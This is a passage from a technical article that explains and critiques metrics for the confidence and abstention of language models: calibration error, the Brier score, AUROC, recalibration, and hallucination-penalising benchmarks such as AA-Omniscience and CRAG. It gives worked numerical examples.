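*Maximum calibration error* is the largest gap in any bin, here also 0.10. It is useful when one badly calibrated range of scores would be dangerous. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5's scores were off by 0.05 in the bin with the highest confidence but by 0.22 in the worst bin.

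### The Brier score

The Brier score averages the squared differences between the scores $c_i$ and the verdicts $z_i$ (1 or 0). In the example,

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (c_i - z_i)^2 = \frac{48(0.1)^2 + 12(0.9)^2 + 20(0.4)^2 + 20(0.6)^2}{100} = 0.206.$$

The 12 wrong answers with a score of 0.9 account for almost half of the total.

The reason for squaring the differences is that it makes honesty the best policy. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule *proper* if forecasters get the best expected result by reporting the probability they actually believe, and *strictly proper* if no other report does as well. Suppose an answer has a chance $p$ of being right and the system reports $q$. The expected penalty is

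$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2,$$

which is lowest when $q = p$ and nowhere else. Without the squares, it would be $p(1-q) + (1-p)q = p + q(1-2p)$. If $p$ is 0.8, this falls as $q$ rises, so a system that is 80% sure would do best by reporting 100%. The logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the system gave to the actual verdict, is also strictly proper. It is harsher than the Brier score, because a wrong answer with a score of 1 brings an infinite penalty.

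If all answers in a bin have the same score, the Brier score splits exactly into three parts. With $\bar z$ for the overall share of right answers, here 0.68,

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(\bar c_b - \bar z_b)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}} - \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(\bar z_b - \bar z)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar z(1-\bar z)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

The values are 0.0100 − 0.0216 + 0.2176 = 0.206. *Resolution* is large when accuracy differs a lot between bins. The *uncertainty* term depends only on overall accuracy and is by far the largest here. Two systems can therefore have quite different Brier scores mainly because one answers more questions correctly.

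### AUROC

AUROC, the probability that a random right answer has a higher score than a random wrong one, measures discrimination alone. The 68 right and 32 wrong answers form 2,176 pairs. In 960 of them, the right answer has 0.9 and the wrong one 0.6. In another 976 the scores are equal, and each tie counts as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{960 + 0.5 \times 976}{2176} \approx 0.67.$$

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would be the same if they had been 0.09 and 0.06. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) argues that this makes AUROC less useful than calibration, because people who see a score of 0.9 will read it as a probability. Other researchers prefer AUROC as a measure of trustworthiness. One argument for it is that developers who have some verdicts can recalibrate the scores afterwards, but recalibration can't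 separate right answers from wrong ones that have the same score.

ECE, the Brier score and AUROC can be computed from just a confidence score and a verdict for each answer, and most tests of language models already produce the verdicts. Yet Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the technical reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

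### Recalibration

To repair the scores in the example, the developer replaces every 0.9 with 0.8 and every 0.6 with 0.5. The table also includes a system that gives every answer a score of 0.68, the overall accuracy.

| Scores | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (0.9 and 0.6) | 0.10 | 0.206 | 0.67 |
| Recalibrated (0.8 and 0.5) | 0 | 0.196 | 0.67 |
| Constant (0.68) | 0 | 0.218 | 0.50 |

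Recalibration removes the miscalibration term of 0.01 from the Brier score and leaves AUROC unchanged, because the order of the answers is the same.

Real scores take many values, so the developer needs a rule that converts any raw score into a probability. *Platt scaling* fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters, $a$ and $b$:

$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(az+b)}}, \qquad z = \ln\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

In the example, $a \approx 0.77$ and $b \approx -0.31$ turn 0.9 into 0.8 and 0.6 into 0.5. A new answer with a raw score of 0.75 would get 0.63. *Temperature scaling* is a simpler version that sets $b$ to zero. Guo and colleagues found it surprisingly effective for classifying images and documents. It can't fully correct the scores in this example, because with $b = 0$ any score above 0.5 stays above 0.5.

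*Isotonic regression* finds the best-fitting set of steps that never go down as the raw score rises, without assuming a particular curve. Suppose ten answers have a score of 0.6, ten have 0.7 and ten have 0.8, and 5, 8 and 6 of them are right. The shares are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.6, so the last step goes down. The procedure pools the two groups that are out of order and gives both their joint share, 14 out of 20. The raw scores 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 become 0.5, 0.7 and 0.7. Pooling creates ties, so isotonic regression can change AUROC slightly, whereas Platt scaling can't if $a$ is positive. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) points out that the method works less well if higher raw scores don't go with a higher chance of being right.

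Developers have to test either method on answers they did not use to fit it. *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023) proves that isotonic regression always has zero calibration error on the data used for fitting, however poor the scores are. Platt scaling has only two parameters, so it needs fewer verdicts, but it will be wrong if the true relationship has a different shape from the curve it fits.

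### How much depends on the bins

ECE depends on how the researcher draws the bins. Suppose 30 of the 40 answers with a score of 0.6 had been right instead of 20. Those scores would be too low by 0.15, while the scores of 0.9 would still be too high by 0.10. With two bins, ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.12. With a single bin, the average score is 0.78 and 78 of the 100 answers are right, so ECE is 0. Merging bins never raises ECE, so wide bins can make a system look better calibrated.

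Narrow bins have the opposite problem, since they hold few answers and can show a gap even when the scores are correct. If ten answers each have a score of 0.8 and an 80% chance of being right, chance alone will produce an average gap of about 0.10. Even with bins of 60 and 40 answers, as in the example, a perfectly calibrated system would have an average ECE of about 0.04.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) uses ten equal-width bins and a separate bin for scores of exactly 1, which express complete certainty. Some equal-width bins can be nearly empty. In *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026), 80% to 98% of scores fell in the two outermost of ten bins for all models but one, so the ECE for those models mostly reflects how reliable their extreme scores are.

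Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, propose using isotonic regression to choose the bins. Each flat step of the fitted line is a bin, so two researchers with the same data will draw the same diagram. The same fit also gives a measure of miscalibration and a version of the three-part Brier decomposition. This method removes the arbitrary choice of bins but not the noise from having few answers. Another option is to report the Brier score, which needs no bins.

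### Calibrated scores that carry no information

The constant score in the table is useless despite its ECE of 0. A constant score can also have a low ECE when it is chosen without knowing the system's accuracy. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) notes that uniformly high confidence produces a low ECE when accuracy is high. For example, a system that is right 97% of the time and always reports 0.95 has an ECE of 0.02.

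The Brier score handles this case better. In the table, the constant has a worse Brier score than the original scores do, although the constant is perfectly calibrated and the original scores are not. This suggests testing published results by comparing a system's Brier score with $\bar z(1-\bar z)$, the score it would get by always reporting its overall accuracy.

In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, Ferrer and colleagues (2026) had language models grade students' short answers and state their confidence in each grade. On the RiceChem data set, GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest ECE of four large models, 0.093, and 75.1% of its grades were correct. But fewer than 1% of its predictions had a confidence below 0.6, and its AUROC was only 0.69. Its Brier score was 0.182, compared with 0.187 for a constant confidence of 0.751. Across the four models and three data sets, a constant equal to the model's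 accuracy would have had a better Brier score than the stated confidence in 10 of 12 cases. An ECE of around 0.1 can therefore mean little on its own. The comparison is a little unfair, because nobody knows the accuracy before checking the grades, and recalibration would probably reverse some of these results.

### Extending the metrics to graded verdicts

If verdicts are grades between 0 and 1, the simplest change is to let $z_i$ be the grade. ECE then compares the average score in each bin with the average grade, and the Brier score becomes the average squared difference between score and grade. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) uses this form of ECE, but its grade is the average performance on a question over several attempts, so it tests whether scores match repeatability. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) extends reliability diagrams based on isotonic regression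 beyond yes-or-no outcomes.

In the opening example, answer A makes a single claim with an 80% chance of being right, and answer B gets exactly eight of ten claims right. ECE on average grades can't distinguish them. Suppose a system gives a score of 0.8 to many answers of each kind. The average grade is 0.8 for both kinds, so ECE is 0 for both. The squared error is 0.16 for A and 0 for B. The 0.16 comes entirely from variation in A's grades, and no other single score would have given a lower error, so the difference doesn't mean that the scores for A are worse.

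The distributions that Huang and colleagues use instead of single scores make a finer test possible. Their *ECE-M* first computes a calibration error for each grade $s$, by comparing the confidence that the system places on $s$ with how often answers actually get that grade. It then weights each error by the frequency of the grade:

$$\text{ECE-M} = \sum_s \Pr(D = s)\;\text{ECE}_s,$$

where $D$ is the degree of correctness. Suppose the system reports "80% fully right, 20% fully wrong" for every answer. For answers like A, ECE-M is 0. For answers like B, every grade is 0.8, the system gave that grade no probability, and ECE-M is 1. If the system instead reports "certainly 0.8", ECE-M is 0 for B and 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 for A.

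ECE-M ignores the distance between grades. If the true grade is 0.8, a system that assigns all its probability to 0.6 scores no better than one that assigns it all to 0. Huang and colleagues therefore add the correlation, across answers, between the expected correctness under the system's distribution and under the evaluator's. Correlation shows whether better answers have higher scores, but not whether the scores are at the right level, so it would stay the same if the system lowered every expected correctness by 0.3.

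Their third metric, *selective F1*, measures how useful the distributions are for choosing answers. Under their abstention rule, the system releases only answers that meet the user's thresholds for confidence and correctness. Precision is the share of released answers that are good enough, and recall is the share of all good-enough answers that the system releases. Selective F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

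Results for three ways of obtaining the distribution, averaged over five models, show how much the metrics can diverge. ASQA contains ambiguous questions that need long answers, and CNNDM contains news articles to summarise.

| Method and data set | ECE-M | Correlation | Selective F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the text, ASQA | 0.282 | 0.007 | 0 |
| Similarity to other samples, ASQA | 0.183 | 0.468 | 0.616 |
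| Repeated true-or-false self-evaluation, CNNDM | 0.785 | 0.112 | 0.906 |

The method in the top row put almost all its confidence on grade 0 for every answer, yet its ECE-M was no worse than that of several more sensible methods. A calculation shows how this can happen. If the true grades are spread evenly over six levels, a system that always puts full confidence on grade 0 has an error of 5/6 for that grade and 1/6 for each of the other five, so its ECE-M is 1/6 × 5/6 + 5/6 × 1/6 ≈ 0.28. The result would be the same for any other grade.

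The bottom row has the opposite problem, with a high selective F1 and poor values on the other two metrics. When most answers are good, a system can get a high selective F1 by releasing nearly everything. In the example with 100 answers, releasing only the 60 with a score of 0.9 gives a precision of 0.80, a recall of 48/68 ≈ 0.71 and an F1 of 0.75. Releasing all 100 gives a precision of 0.68, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.81, so the system does better by ignoring its scores. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the metric favours more capable models. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest selective F1 of the five models on ASQA, but also the worst ECE-M and the lowest correlation.

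Weather forecasters have long used the *ranked probability score*, which avoids some of these problems. It compares the cumulative distributions of the forecast and the outcome, so the penalty grows with the distance between them. With six grades from 0 to 1 and a true grade of 0.8, the penalty is 1 for putting all the probability on 0.6 and 4 for putting it all on 0. The score is also a proper scoring rule, which means a system minimizes its expected penalty by reporting its actual distribution.

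### Turning a share of claims into a chance

Recalibration can also connect the two meanings of a score by using a degree of correctness to estimate a chance. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) do this in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*. They asked four models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, for facts such as the molecular formula of a drug or the energy released when a crystal forms. A program extracted the checkable claims from each response and compared them with databases such as PubChem. The *trust score* of a response is the share of its checked claims that pass.

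If four of five claims pass, the score is 0.8, whether the claim that failed was a side remark or the main claim, such as the formula the user asked for. A score of 0.8 therefore doesn't mean the main claim has an 80% chance of being right. Polat and colleagues used half of 968 responses to estimate how the share of claims that pass relates to the chance that the main claim is right. They tested that estimate on the other half, in which 81% of the main claims were right.

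| Trust score on 484 responses | ECE |
|---|---|
| Raw share of claims that pass | 0.111 |
| After isotonic regression | 0.088 |
| After Platt scaling | 0.060 |

The raw shares were generally too high. Recalibration lowered the Brier score from 0.121 to 0.111. Predicting 0.81 for every response would have scored 0.154, so even the raw share was informative. But the raw share took only a few distinct values, because most responses contained few claims that the program could check.

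Polat and colleagues also asked the models how confident they were. On 958 responses that had both scores, the models' stated confidence had an ECE of 0.139, compared with 0.093 for the raw trust score. The stated confidence averaged 0.87, only 0.04 above the accuracy of 0.83, so most of its calibration error must come from scores that were too high in some bins and too low in others.

The trust score has a large advantage in this comparison, because the program has already looked up the facts. The verdicts on the main claims came from the same databases, and both procedures used the same software to extract claims. A mistake in a database, or a claim that the software can't read, could therefore affect the score and the verdict in the same way and make them agree. Polat and colleagues found one case where the reference values caused errors, because a simple comparison with calculated values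 marked 116 band gaps (a property of semiconductors) as wrong when 107 of them were correct experimental values. They corrected this before reporting results, but nobody has compared the trust score with verdicts from people who worked independently of the databases. The study does show that the share of claims that pass should not be used as a probability without recalibration.

### Comparing models that differ in accuracy

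Researchers often conclude that one model is better calibrated than another because its ECE or Brier score is lower. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, argue that such comparisons mix up calibration and accuracy. Suppose two models give every answer a score of $q$. If a model's accuracy is $a$, then

$$\text{ECE} = |a - q|, \qquad \text{Brier} = q^2 + a(1-2q).$$

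With $q = 0.9$, a model that is right 60% of the time has an ECE of 0.30 and a Brier score of 0.33. A model that is right 80% of the time has an ECE of 0.10 and a Brier score of 0.17. The second model does better on both metrics, although neither model's confidence indicates which answers are right.

Yang and colleagues propose *accuracy-controlled evaluation* (ACE), which makes the comparison in three further ways:

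- *Distribution-aligned* evaluation reweights the answers of the more accurate model. If its accuracy is $a_A$ and the other model's is $a_B$, its right answers get weight $a_B/a_A$ and its wrong ones $(1-a_B)/(1-a_A)$, so that both models have the same weighted accuracy.
- *Instance-aligned* evaluation keeps only the questions that both models answered correctly or both answered wrongly.
- *Candidate-aligned* evaluation has each model score both models' answers, so that the two sets of scores concern the same answers and the same verdicts.

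The results for the stated confidence of two Qwen models on 1,500 TriviaQA questions show how much depends on the choice.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 41.4% | 71.7% |
| Ordinary ECE | 0.328 | 0.206 |
| Distribution-aligned ECE | 0.328 | 0.400 |
| Instance-aligned ECE | 0.270 | 0.276 |
| Candidate-aligned ECE | 0.284 | 0.186 |

The larger model does clearly better in the ordinary comparison, clearly worse after reweighting, practically the same on the shared outcomes, and better again when both models score the same answers.

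Yang and colleagues made 720 such comparisons, covering eight pairs of models, five data sets, three kinds of confidence score, two metrics and the three forms of alignment. In 265 of them (37%), the model with the better ordinary result had the worse aligned result. Some of these reversals were narrow. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the questions, 122 of the 265 remained reversals in at least 95% of the samples. Reversals were much rarer when the models' accuracy differed by less than 10 percentage points.

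The graded version scores answers by degree instead of as right or wrong. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B each wrote 500 programs, graded by the share of tests passed, and 500 texts, graded by the share of instructions followed. Both models also predicted these shares. The larger model's ordinary ECE was 0.080 lower than the smaller model's for programs and 0.058 lower for texts. After the researchers reweighted the larger model's answers to match the smaller model's distribution of grades, its ECE was 0.085 higher for programs and 0.031 higher for texts. Comparing only answers with identical grades also reversed both rankings. These results cover a single pair of models, but they suggest that partial credit doesn't remove the problem.

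An aligned ECE, however, measures something different from an ordinary ECE. With the recalibrated scores in the table of 100 answers, 80% of answers with a score of 0.8 and half of those with 0.5 are right, so ECE is 0. If a researcher reweights these answers to lower the overall accuracy from 68% to 50%, the weighted share of right answers falls to 65% in the upper group and 32% in the lower one, and ECE rises to 0.16. Distribution alignment therefore makes a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident just because it was compared with a weaker one. Selecting questions by whether both models succeeded can have a similar effect.

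The right comparison depends on its purpose. Ordinary ECE suits a user who sees a model's answers along with its scores, at least if the test questions resemble the user's own. It doesn't matter to that user whether a score of 0.9 is nearly accurate because the model judges its answers well or because it makes few mistakes. A researcher who wants to know whether larger models are better at recognising their own errors needs to control for accuracy. AUROC may do this more directly, since it stays the same when right and wrong answers are reweighted to change their proportions. It is also an imperfect control, because the errors a strong model still makes may be harder to recognise.

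### Comparing models with people

ECE and the Brier score have no obvious threshold for "good enough". In *GRACE*, Sung, Fleisig and colleagues (2025) suggest using people as the standard, arguing that users expect a model to detect its own possible errors at least as well as a person does. They held quiz competitions with 243 questions, each a series of clues that starts hard and becomes easier. Teams could interrupt at any time to answer. In the published example, a right answer earns 10 points and an early wrong one loses 5, so teams benefit from answering early only if they are fairly sure. Seventeen human teams played against one another and against GPT-4, GPT-4o and Mistral-7B, and the matches produced 1,749 data points.

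The better models were more accurate than most of the human teams for most of each question, but they interrupted with wrong answers more often. The researchers also had 15 players write down a guess after every clue and indicate whether they would interrupt. For most of the questions, players who had the right answer in mind were more than 50% likely to interrupt, compared with less than 45% for models that had the right answer. Players were usually less likely than models to interrupt with a wrong answer.

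Players in Sung and colleagues' study interrupted more often when right and less often when wrong, which is evidence of better discrimination. The researchers' conclusion is slightly different, that people are generally better calibrated, but players never stated a probability, so nobody can compute their ECE or Brier score. The models, which are now well out of date, also behaved according to a threshold that the researchers had set using older and easier questions. The question writers had revised their clues to mislead GPT-3.5 while keeping them clear to people, which probably gave the human teams an advantage.

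To score models against people, Sung and colleagues introduce *CalScore*. For each question,

$$\text{CalScore} = 1 - r\big(\mathbb{E}_t[(1-h_t)\,g_t\,c_t]\big),$$

where $c_t$ is the model's confidence after clue $t$, $g_t$ is 1 if its guess is right and −1 if it is wrong, $h_t$ measures how far human teams have already answered correctly by then, and $r$ rescales the result to run from 0 to 1. Lower is better. A confident mistake costs most while people are still unsure, when they are least likely to notice it.

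The idea is sensible, but the formula is not a proper scoring rule. If a guess has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected value of $g_t c_t$ is $(2p-1)\,c_t$, so whenever $p$ is above 0.5, a model improves its expected CalScore by raising its confidence to 1. In the example with 100 answers, ignoring $h_t$, the average of $g_t c_t$ falls from 0.324 with the original overconfident scores to 0.288 after recalibration, so CalScore would get worse when the confidence scores become accurate.

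All six models that Sung and colleagues scored did worse on CalScore than on the same formula without $h_t$, and the researchers take this as a sign that the models fall short of people. But the factor $1 - h_t$ gives less weight to late clues, where models are most often right. Even a model that was always right and certain would do worse with the factor than without it, unless no human team had answered correctly. Comparing how often people and models interrupt therefore gives better evidence than CalScore, although the result still depends on which people take part. Sung and colleagues report large differences even among experienced players, and only the stronger ones clearly outperformed the best models.

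## Metrics that put trustworthiness in one number

Several researchers have combined correctness with confidence or abstention in a single score, so that people can compare systems without reading a table of metrics. Any such score has to set the relative weight of each kind of failure. One can work out from its formula which behaviour gets the highest expected score.

### NetTrustScore

Wong, Wang and Hryniowski (2020), in *How Much Can We Really Trust You?*, start from two assumptions. The more confident someone is in a wrong answer, the less we trust them, and the less confident someone is in a right answer, the less we trust them too. They cite psychological experiments in which people who learned how a partner had really performed thought worse of overconfident partners. For an answer with confidence $c$, they define *question-answer trust* as

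$$Q = \begin{cases} c^{\alpha} & \text{if the answer is right} \\ (1-c)^{\beta} & \text{if it is wrong.} \end{cases}$$

NetTrustScore first averages $Q$ over the questions for each possible answer, then averages those averages over the possible answers. If each answer's weight is its share of the questions, the result is the plain average of $Q$ over all questions.

With both exponents set to 1, Wong and colleagues tested four image-recognition networks on 2,500 pictures. The scores ran from 0.713 to 0.776 and ranked the networks in the same order as accuracy, which ran from 64.5% to 75.6%. *Where Does Trust Break Down?* (Hryniowski, Wang and Wong, 2020) then averaged the scores separately for right and wrong answers. ResNet-50 had a higher overall score than MobileNet-V2 (0.776 versus 0.739) but a lower average on wrong answers (0.435 versus 0.507), because it was more confident when it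 was wrong.

The assumptions are plausible as a description of how people judge someone after the answers are known. But a system has to state its confidence beforehand. If it has a chance $p$ of being right, its expected score with both exponents at 1 is

$$p\,c + (1-p)(1-c) = (1-p) + c\,(2p-1).$$

The expected score rises with $c$ whenever $p$ is above 0.5, so a system that is right 70% of the time does best by stating 100%. Its expected score is then 0.70, compared with 0.58 if it states its true accuracy of 70%. The same problem appears in the earlier example of 100 answers, where 48 of the 60 answers with a score of 0.9 were right, as were 20 of the 40 with a score of 0.6.

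| Confidence scores | NetTrustScore (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Original (0.9 and 0.6) | 0.644 | 0.206 |
| Recalibrated (0.8 and 0.5) | 0.608 | 0.196 |
| 1 for every answer | 0.680 | 0.320 |

Making the scores accurate lowers NetTrustScore, and claiming certainty about everything raises it.

Increasing $\beta$ doesn't help to penalise overconfidence, although Wong and colleagues suggest it for uses such as clinical decision support. A wrong answer with a confidence of 1 already gets 0, so a larger $\beta$ only reduces the credit for doubt. With $\beta = 2$, the honest system's expected score falls from 0.58 to 0.52, while the system that always states 100% still gets 0.70.

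Exponents below 1 reduce the exaggeration. If both equal $\gamma$, the expected score is highest when

$$\frac{c}{1-c} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/(1-\gamma)}.$$

For $\gamma = 1/2$, this squares the odds, so a system that is right 70% of the time does best by stating about 84% confidence. For $\gamma = 0.1$, it does best by stating 72%. But as $\gamma$ approaches 0, every answer's score approaches 1, and the metric hardly distinguishes between systems. A proper scoring rule such as the Brier score rewards honesty without this drawback.

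### U-trustworthiness

Vashistha and Farahi (2024), in *U-Trustworthy Models*, reject calibration as the test of trustworthiness. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Trustworthiness is relative to a task. A model is trustworthy to do something in particular, and this requires competence at it.
2. For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to use an answer, competence means getting the highest expected utility. A model is *U-trustworthy* for a class of utility functions if no other model can do better on any of them, once the decision-maker has chosen the best cutoff for each model's scores.
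3. In the tasks they consider, the best policy is to say yes to every case with a score above the cutoff.
4. No model can do better than one whose scores are the true probabilities given the available information.
5. A model that ranks all cases in the same order as those probabilities can produce the same decisions with a different cutoff. It is therefore U-trustworthy too, even if its scores are badly calibrated.

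Calibration is thus unnecessary, and the earlier example of a constant score shows that it is also insufficient. Vashistha and Farahi recommend AUROC (which they call AUC) for comparing models, because a model with the correct ranking has the same AUROC as the true probabilities.

They tested this by predicting which households in the 2019 American Housing Survey owned their homes. Utility was the share of correct decisions at the best cutoff.

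| | Random forest | Logistic regression | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.797 | 0.788 | 0.785 |
| Accuracy | 0.731 | 0.736 | 0.731 |
| Brier score | 0.182 | 0.177 | 0.180 |
| NetTrustScore | 0.580 | 0.591 | 0.598 |
| Highest utility | 0.744 | 0.739 | 0.735 |

The model with the best AUROC has the highest utility, and the model with the best NetTrustScore has the lowest. The evidence is weak, however, because the utilities differ by only 0.005 from one model to the next, and each has a reported uncertainty of 0.004.

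The theorem also covers only models that rank every case correctly. When two rankings are both imperfect, the one with the higher AUROC can be less useful. Suppose a system gives four right answers and four wrong ones, and two scores rank them. The first score puts two right answers at the top, then the four wrong ones, then the other two right ones, and has an AUROC of 0.5. The second puts a wrong answer at the top, then the four right ones, then the other three wrong ones, and has an AUROC of 0.75. A user who gains 1 from each right answer and loses 9 from each wrong one can accept the top two answers under the first score and gain 2. Under the second, accepting anything above a cutoff means accepting the wrong answer at the top, so the user does best to accept nothing.

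A more basic objection is that AUROC suits a company that can set its own cutoff, while a user needs calibrated scores. A company with thousands of verdicts can find the best cutoff by trial, so its scores don't need to be probabilities. A person who sees a single answer with a score of 0.9 has no verdicts and nothing to rank the answer against. If a wrong answer would waste an hour of this person's time and checking takes six minutes, checking is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 10%. The person can apply that rule only if a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance that the answer is right. Vashistha and Farahi accept a limit of this kind, stating that their definition doesn't apply to problems that require an unbiased estimate of risk.

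### Scoring a system that may decline

The person wouldn't need a confidence score if the system declined to answer whenever its chance of being right was too low. Ordinary tests discourage declining. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, points out that on a multiple-choice test with four options, random guessing earns 0.25 points per question on average, while declining earns 0. OpenAI's researchers found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know".

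Their proposal in *Why language models hallucinate* is to state a confidence target $t$ in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. The expected score for answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only if the chance of being right, $p$, is above $t$. A target of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and a target of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. (The paper gives 2 as the penalty for a target of 0.75, but its formula gives 3.)

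In the example with 100 answers, 60 have an 80% chance of being right and 40 have a 50% chance. The best policy changes with the target:

| Target $t$ | Cost of a wrong answer | Answer all 100 | Answer only the 60 | Decline all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 68 | 48 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −28 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −220 | −60 | 0 |

Overconfidence now loses points. At a target of 0.85, a system that relied on its original score of 0.9 would answer the 60 questions and get −20 points, whereas it would get 0 if it declined them.

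A single target only tests whether the system is right about which side of $t$ its chance of success lies on. Using many targets tests its confidence more fully. Suppose we multiply all the points by $1-t$, so that a right answer earns $1-t$ and a wrong one costs $t$, and then average over all targets from 0 to 1. If a system answers whenever its confidence $c$ is above the target, and the verdict $z$ is 1 or 0, its average is

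$$\int_0^c (z-t)\,dt = \frac{z-(c-z)^2}{2}.$$

The squared term is the Brier penalty, so the system scores best overall if it acts on its actual confidence at every target. Evaluators can therefore test a system's confidence without asking it for a number. OpenAI's researchers call the corresponding property *behavioural calibration* and suggest auditing it by comparing accuracy and error rates at different targets.

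They also argue that stating the penalty in the instructions makes comparisons fairer. Otherwise, a cautious system and a bold one may score differently just because they assumed different penalties. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, also focuses on how tests reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues call tests with a stated penalty "open rubric" evaluations and recommend such variants of existing benchmarks, because tests made specifically for hallucination rarely appear on leaderboards.

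Models may need to learn to follow a stated target. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that earlier attempts to train one model for several targets failed to make it distinguish between them, and presents the first training method that succeeded. The method aims for accuracy at or above the target on the questions the model answers, which is less demanding than OpenAI's rule. A system that answers 60 questions with a 95% chance of being right and 40 with a 45% chance meets a 75% target on average. But with a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, it would expect 0 points for answering all 100 and 48 for answering only the 60, so it should have refused the other 40.

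Other metrics score the refusals. *Abstention precision*, which the survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) describes, is the share of refusals that were correct, judged by human labels of which questions a system should decline. Such labels work well for questions that nobody can answer. For other questions, the right decision depends on how likely the system is to answer correctly, so the same label can't be right for both a strong system and a weak one.

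### The AA-Omniscience Index

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, use a fixed penalty of 1. Their test, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, originally had 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics, which models answer without tools. An automatic judge sorts the answers into correct ($n_c$), partially correct ($n_p$), incorrect ($n_i$) and not attempted ($n_a$). Then

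$$\text{index} = 100 \cdot \frac{n_c - n_i}{n_c+n_p+n_i+n_a}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{n_i}{n_p+n_i+n_a}.$$

A penalty of 1 corresponds to a target of 0.5. The instructions tell models that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but don't state the penalty. A model that answers only when it is 90% sure follows these instructions, but it scores lower on average because it declines questions it has a 70% chance of getting right.

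When the test came out in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above 0, and Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, 39% each, but GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81%, compared with 64% for Grok 4. These rates imply an index of about −10 for GPT-5 and about 0 for Grok 4.

A model that declined every question would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues see this as a limitation and suggest a future version might lower the penalty to 0.5. But if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the index correctly ranked most of these models below one that never answers. A penalty of 0.5 would also lower the target to one third, so answers with a 40% chance of being right would earn points on average.

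Scores on the original version have since risen a great deal, and Artificial Analysis later reported a top score of 44, for GPT-6 Astra. A new version has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy, so its scores are not comparable with the old ones. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* puts Claude Fable 5.2 first, with a score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The gap between these figures means that about 12% of its answers were wrong, which leaves about 9% that were partially correct or not attempted. Its hallucination rate, the share of questions it got wrong among those it did not get right, was therefore roughly 12/21, or 57%.

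Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but a low rate alone is weak evidence of knowledge, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the third-lowest rate, 8%.

Artificial Analysis also publishes an Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests and doesn't use the net score. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. With these weights, a model can lose points by replacing "I don't know" with a right answer. For example, a model with 79% right, 12% wrong and 9% declined gets 7.9 points for accuracy and 2.14 for its hallucination rate, or 10.04 in total. If it correctly answers another 1% of the questions instead of declining them, its accuracy rises to 80%. But its hallucination rate also rises, from 12/21 to 12/20, because the rate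 is calculated only over questions the model didn't answer correctly. The total falls to 10.00. The net score doesn't have this problem, because each right answer adds the same amount.

### Answers based on retrieved documents

CRAG, a benchmark that researchers at Meta published in 2024, tests systems that retrieve documents before they answer. Its scale gives 1 for a perfect answer, 0.5 for an acceptable one with minor flaws, 0 for a missing answer and −1 for a wrong one. If the probabilities of a perfect, acceptable and wrong answer are $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$, the expected score is

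$$p_1 + 0.5\,p_2 - p_3.$$

The extra grade lets a system earn some credit for a vaguer answer when it might get the exact one wrong. Suppose it has a 60% chance of getting an exact figure right and a 90% chance of giving an acceptable rounded figure, and any other answer is wrong. The exact figure has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and the rounded figure 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.35, so the system should round. The AA-Omniscience Index gives partially correct answers 0 points, so the rounded figure would have an expected score of −0.1, which is worse than declining to answer. Whether a rounded figure deserves credit depends on what the user needs it for, since it may be fine for a pub quiz but not for a tax return.

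Neither scale checks where an answer came from. Trust-Score, which Song and colleagues introduced in 2024, does. (It is unrelated to the TrustScore of Zheng and colleagues.) The argument for it is that a system meant to rely on documents should answer only when they contain the answer, and should cite the passages that support it. The metric averages three F1 scores:

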